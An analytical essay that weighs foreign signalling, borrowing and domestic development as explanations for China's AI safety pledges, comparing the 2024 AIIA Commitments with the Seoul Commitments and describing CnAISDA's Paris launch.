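# Are Chinese AI safety documents written for foreign audiences? The evidence from their release and framing

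## Three explanations and what would tell them apart

Since late 2024, Chinese AI companies, research institutes and state bodies have published several documents on AI safety. Seventeen companies signed a list of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Two months later, a group of institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. In July 2025, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. A national standards committee first issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has since revised it. Several of these releases came close to an international AI event, which raises the question of whether they were meant mainly for foreign readers.

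There are three common explanations. Foreign-audience signalling means releasing or wording a document so that readers abroad form a certain view of China or its companies. Borrowing means taking a document's content from foreign or international sources. Independent development means the content grew out of Chinese policy, law or research without a foreign source.

### The summits, the institutes and the word anquan

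The international events begin with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government invited China despite considerable opposition. A Chinese delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the summit, the UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes (AISIs). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes AISIs as government-backed bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. The British institute has more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. It tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack.

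At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to set risk thresholds for their models. A group of governments that did not include China also agreed there to build a network of AI safety institutes (AISIs). When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists observers' guesses at the time about why China was not a member. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing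 an institute and then not being invited. Nobody outside seems to know which is right.

China holds its own annual event, the World AI Conference (WAIC), in Shanghai. In 2024 the organisers combined it with a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", so it draws both domestic and foreign audiences, which makes it hard to classify.

The Mandarin word *anquan* (安全) is hard to interpret in these documents because it means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for "AI safety institute", "national security" and "cybersecurity". Xi Jinping regularly pairs it with "development" as two goals to balance, so Chinese officials have good domestic reasons to use it. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, for instance, requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which according to Singer and colleagues are mainly about politically sensitive content. An English reader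 who sees "safety evaluation" may think instead of tests of whether a model could help with bioweapons or escape human control.

### Where the content came from, and whom the release was for

Borrowing and independent development are competing explanations of where a document's content came from, while signalling concerns whom its release was for. A text can therefore copy a foreign model without being propaganda, or grow out of Chinese law and still be a performance. Each combination of origin and purpose has at least one plausible example.

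The December 2024 commitments are the clearest case of borrowed content put to domestic use. Singer and colleagues call them China's domestic version of the Seoul pledge and interpret them as a foreign idea being adopted because it suited Chinese interests. CnAISDA also borrows an idea, but it addresses a foreign audience. Its speakers introduced it abroad as China's counterpart to an AISI, and its first website was only in English, as DigiChina noted.

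In 2018, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published an AI security framework that is an example of home-grown content for a home audience. The international AI safety community had hardly formed by then, and the first AISI was five years away. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese foreign ministry published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, is a fair candidate for the remaining combination, home-grown content for readers abroad. It set out a Chinese position on how the world should govern AI, in line with an ambition that the State Council had stated as early as 2017.

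Who a document was written for is little evidence of whether the people who signed it intend to act on it. CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it chiefly to gain a place in global discussions. They also judge that the scientists who built it are worried about catastrophic risks. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humanity would face elimination if it did nothing about AI. A body's sponsors can therefore value it for its role abroad while its members sincerely care about its work. Judging whether signatories intend to act requires some theory of when statements deserve belief.

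### Costly signals

The starting point is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which models an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see how much education the applicant has. Applicants in the first of two groups are worth 1 to the employer, and those in the second are worth 2. Education of level *y* costs a member of the first group *y* and a member of the second *y*/2. For simplicity, Spence assumes that education adds nothing to productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

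A less productive applicant will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and a more productive one will acquire it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, for example, the less productive applicant gets 0.5 with education and 1 without it, while the more productive applicant gets 1.25 with education. Only the more productive applicants acquire education, so the employer can tell the two groups apart.

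Education is informative here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone *y*, both groups would make the same choice at every threshold and the employer would learn nothing from it. The same condition applies to safety pledges. An expensive launch event is no evidence of good faith if it costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same. Giving outside testers access to an unreleased model is some evidence, because a company that already tests carefully has less to lose from it than one that does no testing.

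Spence also separates signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, which the sender cannot. A company chooses a document's release date, language and wording, so these are signals. Seen from 2025, CAICT's 2018 framework is closer to an index, because nobody can go back and tailor it to a later summit. This makes older Chinese texts valuable evidence.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) applied the idea to governments and distinguished two ways a leader can make a message costly. Leaders sink costs when they take an action that is expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because a domestic political audience would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries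 a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the model doesn't explain why real leaders sometimes bluff.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two respects at once: when the cost falls, and whether it depends on what the sender does next. That leaves room for two more. Installment costs fall in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI:

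| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, in any case | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in any case | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now, recoverable by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

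Most Chinese safety documents, like most Western ones, belong in the first row if they belong anywhere. In Quek's experiments, signals of the first three types gained credibility only when their cost was high, and a low cost was no better than none. Reducible costs were the exception and helped even when small. It is far from certain that these findings carry over from crises between states to company pledges. If they do, a promise that would be mildly embarrassing to break deserves about as much belief as one that would not be embarrassing to break at all.

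It is also unclear who would punish a Chinese AI company for breaking a safety pledge. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that domestic audience costs rarely come into play even for threats by democratic leaders, the case for which theorists devised the concept. A Chinese AI company faces regulators, customers and the Party leadership rather than voters, and each of these may or may not notice a broken pledge and mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises similar doubts about promises the United States might make to its rivals, so the problem is not peculiar to China. It adds that a sender's intentions can change. Staff leave and priorities shift, so a promise that was honest when made can go unkept. A pledge broken in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what its signatories intended in 2024.

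### When cheap talk is worth listening to

The opposite of a costly signal is cheap talk, a statement that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be useful, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* with the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a firm that has to place her in a demanding or an undemanding job.

In their first version, Sally wants the demanding job if her ability is high and the other job if it is low. She gains nothing by lying, so Rayco can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In a third version, which goes back to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, Sally wants Rayco to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she lands in a job she cannot do. Rayco can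 still learn something from what she says, but only imprecisely, and the further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer her claims have to be.

For safety documents, the test is whether the sender would want the reader to believe the claim even if it were false. A company telling foreign customers that its models are safe clearly would, like the Sally who wants the better job regardless. A government has less reason to misstate its fears if it is worried about an accident in its own laboratories and wants other countries to share what they know about preventing one. So the fact that a text's claims are easy to make is not enough reason to dismiss it. Vagueness doesn't reliably indicate bad faith either, because it would also occur when the sender and reader share only some interests.

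A published document usually has more than one audience. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that the presence of one audience may make what a speaker tells the other more credible or less credible. If a company publishes the same promise in Chinese and English, a regulator at home can ask about it. A promise published only in English avoids that check. But a company that wants to assure foreigners that it is cautious and its own government that it is moving fast may choose wording that commits it to nothing.

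### The possible audiences

"Foreign audience" is too broad a term, because the possible readers want different things. China might benefit from reassuring the US government, which restricts its access to technology. For example, the US has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell to an organisation. But the Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's AI order in January 2025, and in Paris the next month Vice President Vance spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety". Safety language was therefore a poor way to win over the US government in early 2025. If that government was the target, the signalling explanation is weaker for documents from that period.

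European governments were better prospects. Britain, for example, had argued for China's presence at Bletchley, and its AISI had contacted Chinese organisations. A document meant for developing countries would probably contain less about catastrophic risk and more about infrastructure, training and the United Nations, China's preferred venue for such matters. Foreign customers of Chinese models would mostly want assurance that the models are reliable and will not get them into legal trouble. CSET points out that companies may weigh the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. A document may impress foreigners even if nobody planned it, so its reception abroad is poor evidence of its purpose.

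Foreigners easily overlook the documents' domestic audiences. In July 2024 the Party leadership, meeting at the Third Plenum, set the goal of establishing a supervision and regulation system for AI *anquan*. After that, an institute or company could use a safety document to show that it was doing what the leadership had asked. Ministries also compete over AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the industry ministry have all shaped Chinese AI rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has recently taken a larger part. During 2024 groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become China's AISI. A group can use a safety framework to claim a role in this kind of competition, in which case foreign readers are not the intended audience.

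### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead one to expect different things in four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Foreign-audience signalling | Borrowing | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Just before or during a foreign event | Some months after the foreign model appears | After Party decisions, laws or earlier Chinese drafts |
| Language and publicity | English at once or first; launch abroad; little publicity in China | Chinese first; perhaps an open reference to the model | Chinese only, or English much later |
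| Wording | Terms familiar abroad; different emphasis in the two languages; few operational details | The structure, thresholds and definitions of the foreign text | Terms from Chinese law and Party documents; risks that foreign texts leave out |
| Later practice | Little once the event has passed, or follow-up that only foreigners see | Steps that resemble foreign practice, adapted to Chinese institutions | Chinese standards, tests and enforcement |

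None of these is decisive, and timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The foreign documents that Chinese institutes copy often come out at summits, as the Seoul pledge did, so an institute that copies one promptly will also publish soon after a summit. A release at WAIC fits two of the explanations equally well, because the conference is an obvious date for a Chinese body addressing a Chinese audience and also the week when the most foreign AI specialists are in Shanghai.

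Language and publicity are better evidence of the intended audience, particularly where the Chinese and English versions differ. For instance, CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. But a company with customers abroad may translate everything it publishes, in which case an English version of its safety policy is not evidence that the policy was written for foreign readers.

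Wording is the best evidence of where a document's content came from, but rather poor evidence of its intended audience. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so finding "safety" in both an English translation and a Western original proves nothing. The comparison has to be between the risks the two texts name and the actions they require. If both oblige a developer to stop when a model reaches a given ability, the overlap is unlikely to be chance. A general promise to keep AI controllable could appear in both without borrowing, since Chinese scientists and officials were writing about human control of AI by 2021 at the latest, when the science ministry published ethical norms that included it.

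What companies do after signing a pledge is the most direct evidence of their sincerity. Chinese companies' records need to be compared with those of Western companies, which also fall short of their pledges. If Chinese companies keep their promises about as often as foreign signatories of similar pledges do, their failures are not evidence that Chinese companies in particular sign for show.

### Two illustrative calculations

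Both calculations use invented numbers. They are meant to show how far evidence of this sort can move a reasonable person.

Suppose there are four major one-day foreign AI events in a year, and a release counts as "near" an event if it falls within 14 days on either side. Each window then covers 29 days, so four windows that don't overlap cover 116 days, or about 32% of the year. If release dates were random, about 32% of documents would therefore come out near an event. Among five documents with independent random dates, three or more would fall near an event about 19% of the time. All five would do so only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would be striking, provided nobody had chosen the five because they came out near summits.

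The result also depends heavily on which events are counted and how wide the window is. Counting WAIC as a fifth event raises the share to about 40%. Keeping four events but widening the window to 30 days raises it to 67%, so most dates would look "suspicious". Anyone arguing from timing has to choose the events and the window before looking at the dates.

The other calculation is about broken promises. Suppose a company that is purely signalling, with no intention of acting, would break a given pledge 80% of the time and keep it the other 20% because doing so happens to be convenient. Suppose a company with a sincere but weak commitment would break it 60% of the time, because of competition, staff shortages or a change of mind. Someone who starts at even odds between the two and learns that the pledge was broken should multiply the odds by 80/60. That gives odds of 4 to 3, or about a 57%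 chance of pure signalling, barely up from 50%.

A kept pledge shifts the odds more than a broken one. It is 20% likely under pure signalling and 40% likely under weak commitment, so it lowers the probability of pure signalling from 50% to 33%. Five broken pledges would raise that probability from 50% to 81% if they were independent. They are unlikely to be independent, because Chinese AI companies share a market and regulators, and a single change in either could explain all five.

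An act that pure signallers almost never perform would be far more informative. Suppose a company would delay a profitable model for failing its own safety test 2% of the time under pure signalling and 10% of the time under weak commitment. A single such delay would then lower the probability of pure signalling from 50% to about 17%. The absence of such delays is only weak evidence, because they are rare under either hypothesis.

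## The AI Safety Commitments of Chinese companies, December 2024

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) and published them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body it leads, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry should govern AI safety. Seventeen companies signed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, gives the date as 24 December 2024. AGORA, an American database of AI policies, gives 1 December. This is probably a placeholder for the month, since AGORA also dates TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) to 1 September.

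The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, as well as the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. Moonshot, a start-up whose models competed with DeepSeek's at the time, did not sign.

It is unclear when an English version appeared. AGORA holds one under the title China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT's official English text of July 2025 repeats most of it almost word for word, so the translation probably came from CAICT or AIIA rather than AGORA's editors. The AGORA version lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology", names few foreign readers would recognise. AGORA's editors may have translated the names themselves, but if AIIA supplied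 the list, it made little effort to tell foreigners who had signed.

The companies signed the commitments on 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, about a month after the network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco, and 48 days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The date falls outside a 30-day window around any of these events, and Christmas Eve is a poor day to seek attention in Europe or America. But the date doesn't rule out that someone wanted signatures to show in Paris, since they would have had to collect them beforehand.

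The timing fits the domestic calendar at least as well as the foreign one. The Third Plenum had called for supervision of AI *anquan* in July. In December the industry ministry set up a technical committee on AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance, and CAICT released *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on how companies should manage AI risks. But seven months is a plausible time for an industry body to adapt a foreign text, so the timing is also compatible with borrowing.

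### The text beside the Seoul Commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments, initially had 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung and Zhipu. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, but would leave the thresholds to the next summit, in France. The strongest promise, reported in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, was that the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

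The AIIA Commitments have six clauses. The table sets them against the corresponding parts of the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | AIIA Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier models | AI in general, with extra attention to large models |
| Safety organisation | Internal governance with assigned roles and resources | A named leader and a specialised team (clause 1) |
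| Testing | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update; tests of large models' reasoning and of their reliability in fields such as medicine and law (clause 2) |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for severe risks, which each company sets | "Realistic" risk baselines, which each company sets (clause 1) |
| When a model reaches a limit | Measures stated in advance; in the extreme, no development or deployment | No promise |
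| Open source | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures (clause 1) |
| Data | No separate promise | Defences against data poisoning, encryption, access controls (clause 3) |
| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity, chiefly to protect unreleased models from theft | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response (clause 4) |
| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Public information on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses (clause 5) |
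| Research | Societal risks of frontier models; AI for the world's greatest challenges | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; AI for society's challenges (clause 6) |

Both pledges include red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find out how it fails, but they focus on different dangers. In Seoul, companies promised to look for severe threats, such as a model's ability to help with a major cyberattack. An AIIA signatory could do much of what clause 2 emphasises by checking whether its model gives reliable medical or legal advice. The clause's stated aims include better performance as well as safety, so some of the testing is ordinary quality control.

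The "risk baseline" in clause 1 is the closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text. The Chinese wording asks companies to set baselines that fit their actual needs (符合实际需求), which gives them considerable discretion. Neither the Chinese nor the English version commits signatories to any particular action when a model falls short. Most, if not all, of the Seoul signatories had not set their thresholds by December 2024 either, but they had promised to set them and to say what they would do if a model exceeded them. Concordia AI drew the same distinction, finding that the two sets of commitments overlap on transparency and basic safety research but that Seoul puts more emphasis on critical thresholds.

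The most important difference between the two documents is that the Seoul promise could, at least on paper, require a signatory to give up a product, while a company can honour every clause of the AIIA Commitments without ever delaying a model.

### Singer's argument for direct inspiration

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known case that the Chinese text derives from the foreign one. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he listed the promises common to both: red-teaming, transparency about models' abilities and limits, internal safety structures, research into the risks of large models, and the use of AI on global problems. He concluded from these similarities, and from "sometimes identical language", that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the AIIA Commitments.

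He also argued that a borrowed text would carry a domestic label because ideas about governance last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The authorities therefore often start a domestic project in the Party's vocabulary before they join a foreign one. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

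The identical English wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original is in Chinese. A translator who knew the Seoul text could have produced matching English even if the drafters had never read it. In a small example from clause 5, the English refers to a model's "capabilities", the usual word in Western safety documents, while the Chinese has 功能, which is closer to "functions". The drafters could have used 能力, the ordinary Chinese word for capabilities, as they did in clause 2.

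Other resemblances are visible even in translation. In clause 5, companies promise to disclose what a model does, the fields it suits and its limitations, and the Seoul text has the same three items. A more telling match is the promise in clause 6 to develop and deploy AI that helps with society's challenges, which is odd in a safety pledge because it is a promise to build useful products. Two groups writing independently might both think of testing and transparency, but they would be less likely to both include this promise.

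The Seoul commitments may not have been the only source. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) listed promises that American companies intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues, including red-teaming, public reports on capabilities and limitations, and using AI for society's greatest challenges. The Seoul commitments repeat much of this list but change "society's" to "the world's". The Chinese text has "society", which is slightly closer to the American version, though one common word is weak evidence. CAICT could have worked from either document or from a Chinese summary of both. Singer's conclusion that the text has a foreign model is therefore more certain than his conclusion that the model was the Seoul commitments.

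CAICT is unlikely to have left risk thresholds out of the Commitments through ignorance. Its December 2024 report on risk management openly combined international experience with Chinese industry practice. In early 2025, within three months of the signing, CAICT asked signatories to describe how they were carrying out the Commitments and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI. Both are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer sets risk thresholds for its most capable models and says what it will do when they reach them.

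### What the domestic explanation accounts for

AIIA had drafted an industry pledge long before Seoul. New America's *Translation* (2019) covers the draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which the alliance released on 31 May 2019 and left open for comment for a month. The draft dealt with ethics, safety and standards, and used the phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控), which is common in Chinese technology policy. Domestic precedent is therefore enough to explain the form of the 2024 document, a voluntary pledge that companies sign under the alliance's name.

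The earlier pledge also had regulatory consequences. Singer reports that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this had a reason to take part in 2024, because a voluntary clause might later become regulation and signatories might hope to influence it. In that case, the audience is the industry ministry. This history is consistent with Singer's view that the content was foreign.

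Chinese law explains most of what the AIIA text adds. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already required network operators to name a person responsible for security and to prepare emergency plans. The Data Security Law of 2021 put similar duties on companies that handle important data, and the generative AI rules of 2023 covered the accuracy of training data. Clauses 3 and 4 commit companies to much the same things. The named safety leader in clause 1 could have come from these laws as easily as from the Seoul commitments, so it shouldn't count as evidence of borrowing.

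A company that already had to encrypt data and prepare for security incidents gave up little by promising to do so. Clauses 3 and 4 may still be useful because they extend familiar duties to AI systems, but they provide little evidence of a company's intentions.

The open-source provision also has a plausible domestic origin. Chinese developers released many of their best models for anyone to download, and Singer noted that companies such as DeepSeek were especially competitive in this area. A domestic drafter would have been very unlikely to omit open source. The preamble is written in Party language. Its phrase about using high-level *anquan* to safeguard high-quality development (以高水平安全保障高质量发展) is standard in official documents.

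Neither copying from the Seoul commitments nor Chinese law explains the whole text. The transparency clause and the promise to solve society's problems look borrowed from Seoul, while the data and infrastructure clauses look like Chinese security law applied to a new technology. The term "red-teaming" came from abroad, but it was so widespread by late 2024 that its presence is weak evidence of copying. Leaving out Seoul's thresholds was a Chinese choice, whether the drafters started from the Seoul text and removed them or started from Chinese law and decided not to add them.

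### Why so few Chinese companies signed in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. According to Singer, the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, so the others had the opportunity to sign. He doesn't report why they declined.

The companies may have disliked the red lines, which Singer suggests could have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Political risk may also have deterred them. A promise to the British and South Korean governments to stop work on a model is sensitive for a Chinese company, and a state-owned one such as China Mobile could hardly make it without first asking its own government. A pledge from the industry ministry's think tank carried no such risk, and refusing to sign it might have been more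 awkward than signing.

The eventual list of Seoul signatories favours the second reason. The organisers kept the list open, and MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI had joined by early February 2025. MiniMax also joined, bringing the Chinese total to three, all of them start-ups. None of the large platform companies and neither of the state-owned telecoms groups had joined by September 2025, when CAICT counted 20 Seoul signatories.

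But a lack of political cover can't fully explain why the domestic version omits the thresholds, because CAICT could have provided that cover and kept them. Their omission suggests that the content mattered to the companies, the ministry or both. Zhipu's two signatures show only that at least one Chinese developer could accept thresholds.

Fourteen of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA Commitments did not sign the Seoul Commitments. This is a problem for the view that they signed to impress foreigners, because the Seoul Commitments were better known, available in English, and signed by OpenAI and Google. It is also a problem for part of Singer's account. In January 2025, he hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris, as the government had signed the Bletchley Declaration after launching its own initiative. Two did, but for the rest, the domestic pledge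 seems to have been a substitute for the foreign one rather than a step towards it.

### The revision of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several other institutes presented a revised text at a WAIC session that CnAISDA organised. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reposted CAICT's announcement with the full text in Chinese and English. The Chinese title had changed from "AI Safety Commitments" to "China AI Safety Commitments Framework" (中国人工智能安全承诺框架). The English title was now "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", which translates *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". The addition of "China" makes most sense for a document that will stand beside those of other countries, although Chinese bodies often put the word in their titles.

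The first five clauses stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an account of the conference. Clause 6, which had been mainly about research, now also included a promise to prevent risks in frontier fields and to assess more closely how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI pointed out that the new version no longer mentioned AI agents or robots and didn't define the frontier risks.

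In December, companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the document's only reference to systems that escape human control. The July clause is broader in that it covers misuse by people, but it leaves out loss of control.

A text written to please foreign AI safety specialists would probably have been more explicit. At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. He or his colleagues could have put that list in clause 6, where specialists abroad would have recognised it. The Shanghai AI Lab, which helped present the revision, published its own framework with red lines in the same week, so the presenters also had thresholds they could have used, but they left them out of the companies' pledge a second time. The wording may be vague because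 companies and ministries also had to accept it.

Clause 7, which was new, commits companies to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share experience and best practice in finding, assessing and reducing risks. It also covers public education and training, which have no particular connection with foreigners. The Seoul text already contained a promise to share information, so the revision brought the two documents closer on this point. AIIA's 2019 draft had also dealt with international engagement, which gave clause 7 a domestic precedent.

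The clause is weak evidence of good intentions, because companies can keep it by attending conferences, which a company with no interest in safety might be just as willing to do. It is stronger evidence of the intended audience, particularly together with the differences between the two language versions. In two places, the English explicitly refers to the wider world where the Chinese does not. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English preamble refers to the trust of "the international community". In clause 7, the Chinese refers to helping close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), which could mean the gap between young and old people in China, while the English has the "global intelligence divide".

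Two phrases are little evidence, and a translator could have made such changes without instructions. The December English already had "the global community" in the preamble, so that adjustment may date from the first translation. Even so, publishing in both languages at once through CnAISDA, which mainly represents China abroad, is what one would expect if the text was meant as a signal to foreign audiences. Most of the content had not changed since December. The same five clauses that companies had signed without much foreign publicity were now part of China's presentation to an international conference.

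CAICT also told readers in China, in Chinese, that foreign colleagues at the conference had highly appreciated the companies' voluntary commitments, and that it would contribute "Chinese wisdom" to global governance. 汪 (2025), writing for the technology site IThome on 30 July, reproduced the announcement and both versions of the text for general readers in China. Foreign approval was useful domestically because CAICT could present it to the ministry and the companies as proof that the project was working.

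### Did DeepSeek sign the revised version?

By July 2025 five more companies had signed the pledge. Concordia AI lists them as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is a leading developer of frontier models. Their signatures would do little to reassure a foreigner worried about catastrophic risk, but they make sense for an industry alliance that wants broad participation at home.

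*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives a different impression, saying that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. If DeepSeek had signed in December and refused in July, that would be a bad sign, since it was by then China's most famous AI company. But perhaps nobody had asked companies to sign the July text, in which case there was no second round of signatures for DeepSeek to miss.

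CAICT's documents support the objection. Its announcement of the July Framework describes the text as launched by the members of CnAISDA, with CAICT leading the work, and includes no list of company signatures. CAICT's January 2026 report attributes 22 signatories to the December 2024 Commitments and describes the Framework as a later release with no signatories of its own. According to the report, 18 companies published accounts of their safety practices in July 2025 under six headings, which correspond to the six clauses of the Commitments, not the seven of the Framework.

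The 17 original signatories and five new ones add up to 22, the total that CAICT still reported six months later. Concordia AI described the five as joining the original group, so there is no sign that DeepSeek or any other company withdrew. DeepSeek's signature on the December text therefore still counts, and its absence from the July text is not evidence of a refusal.

The Framework is more than a work plan. It takes the form of a pledge, with seven commitments and a preamble in which its sponsors accept public oversight. CAICT also said that it would carry out the Framework with "the signatory companies" (签署企业), apparently meaning those that had signed the earlier document. It is unclear whether these companies regard themselves as bound by clause 7 and the new parts of clause 6. Institutes back the promises on international cooperation and frontier misuse in the version that China presented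 to the world, but as far as the published record shows, no company has signed them.

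## The launch of China's AI safety association in Paris, February 2025

CnAISDA, the association that presented the revised commitments in Shanghai, had first appeared in public in Paris less than six months earlier. Observers abroad learned of it from the programme of the AI Action Summit. An official list of side events and a registration page both called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". On 6 February 2025, five days before the launch, DigiChina published the little information it could find about the association.

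The website was unfinished and had many broken links. It listed ten experts but not their roles. It also listed eight member institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The last two belong to the industry ministry. It was unclear who, if anyone, ran the association. The domain name contained "aisi", which matches the foreign abbreviation for an AI safety institute but not CnAISDA's own initials.

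Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was the first prominent person to explain the association. On 10 February, at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit, someone asked her why China had no AI safety institute. She answered that China did have an equivalent, a network established "with government support". She said that many Chinese ministries, institutes and companies already worked on AI safety, and a network would let all of them take part. Her answer appears in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which she heads.

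The launch followed on 11 February. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance co-organised the event. According to its report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 experts took part and over 150 people registered. Xue Lan, the institute's dean and an adviser to China's State Council, chaired the event. He said that the association would represent the Chinese side in dealings with AI safety institutes worldwide, and that its purpose was to implement an existing Chinese policy, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Foreign speakers included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk.

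Much of the programme had little to do with catastrophic risk. The organisers' stated theme was progress in AI technology and its application. The director of an industry ministry laboratory described AI's use in farming, commerce and healthcare, and a Tsinghua law professor said that security should not become an excuse for sacrificing development. Singer and colleagues give the event a different title, "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which is almost identical to the title of the document CnAISDA handed out there. A foreigner who knew only that title would have expected the speakers to say more about safety than they did.

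On 12 February the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, published an article by Fu Ying titled "Cooperation for AI Safety Must Transcend Geopolitical Interference". She again presented the network as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. She conceded that few people saw much promise in cooperation while geopolitical tension lasted, but urged the leading AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks. She ended by defending open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had been on a panel with her two days earlier. Bengio has warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that being open helps people find problems in them.

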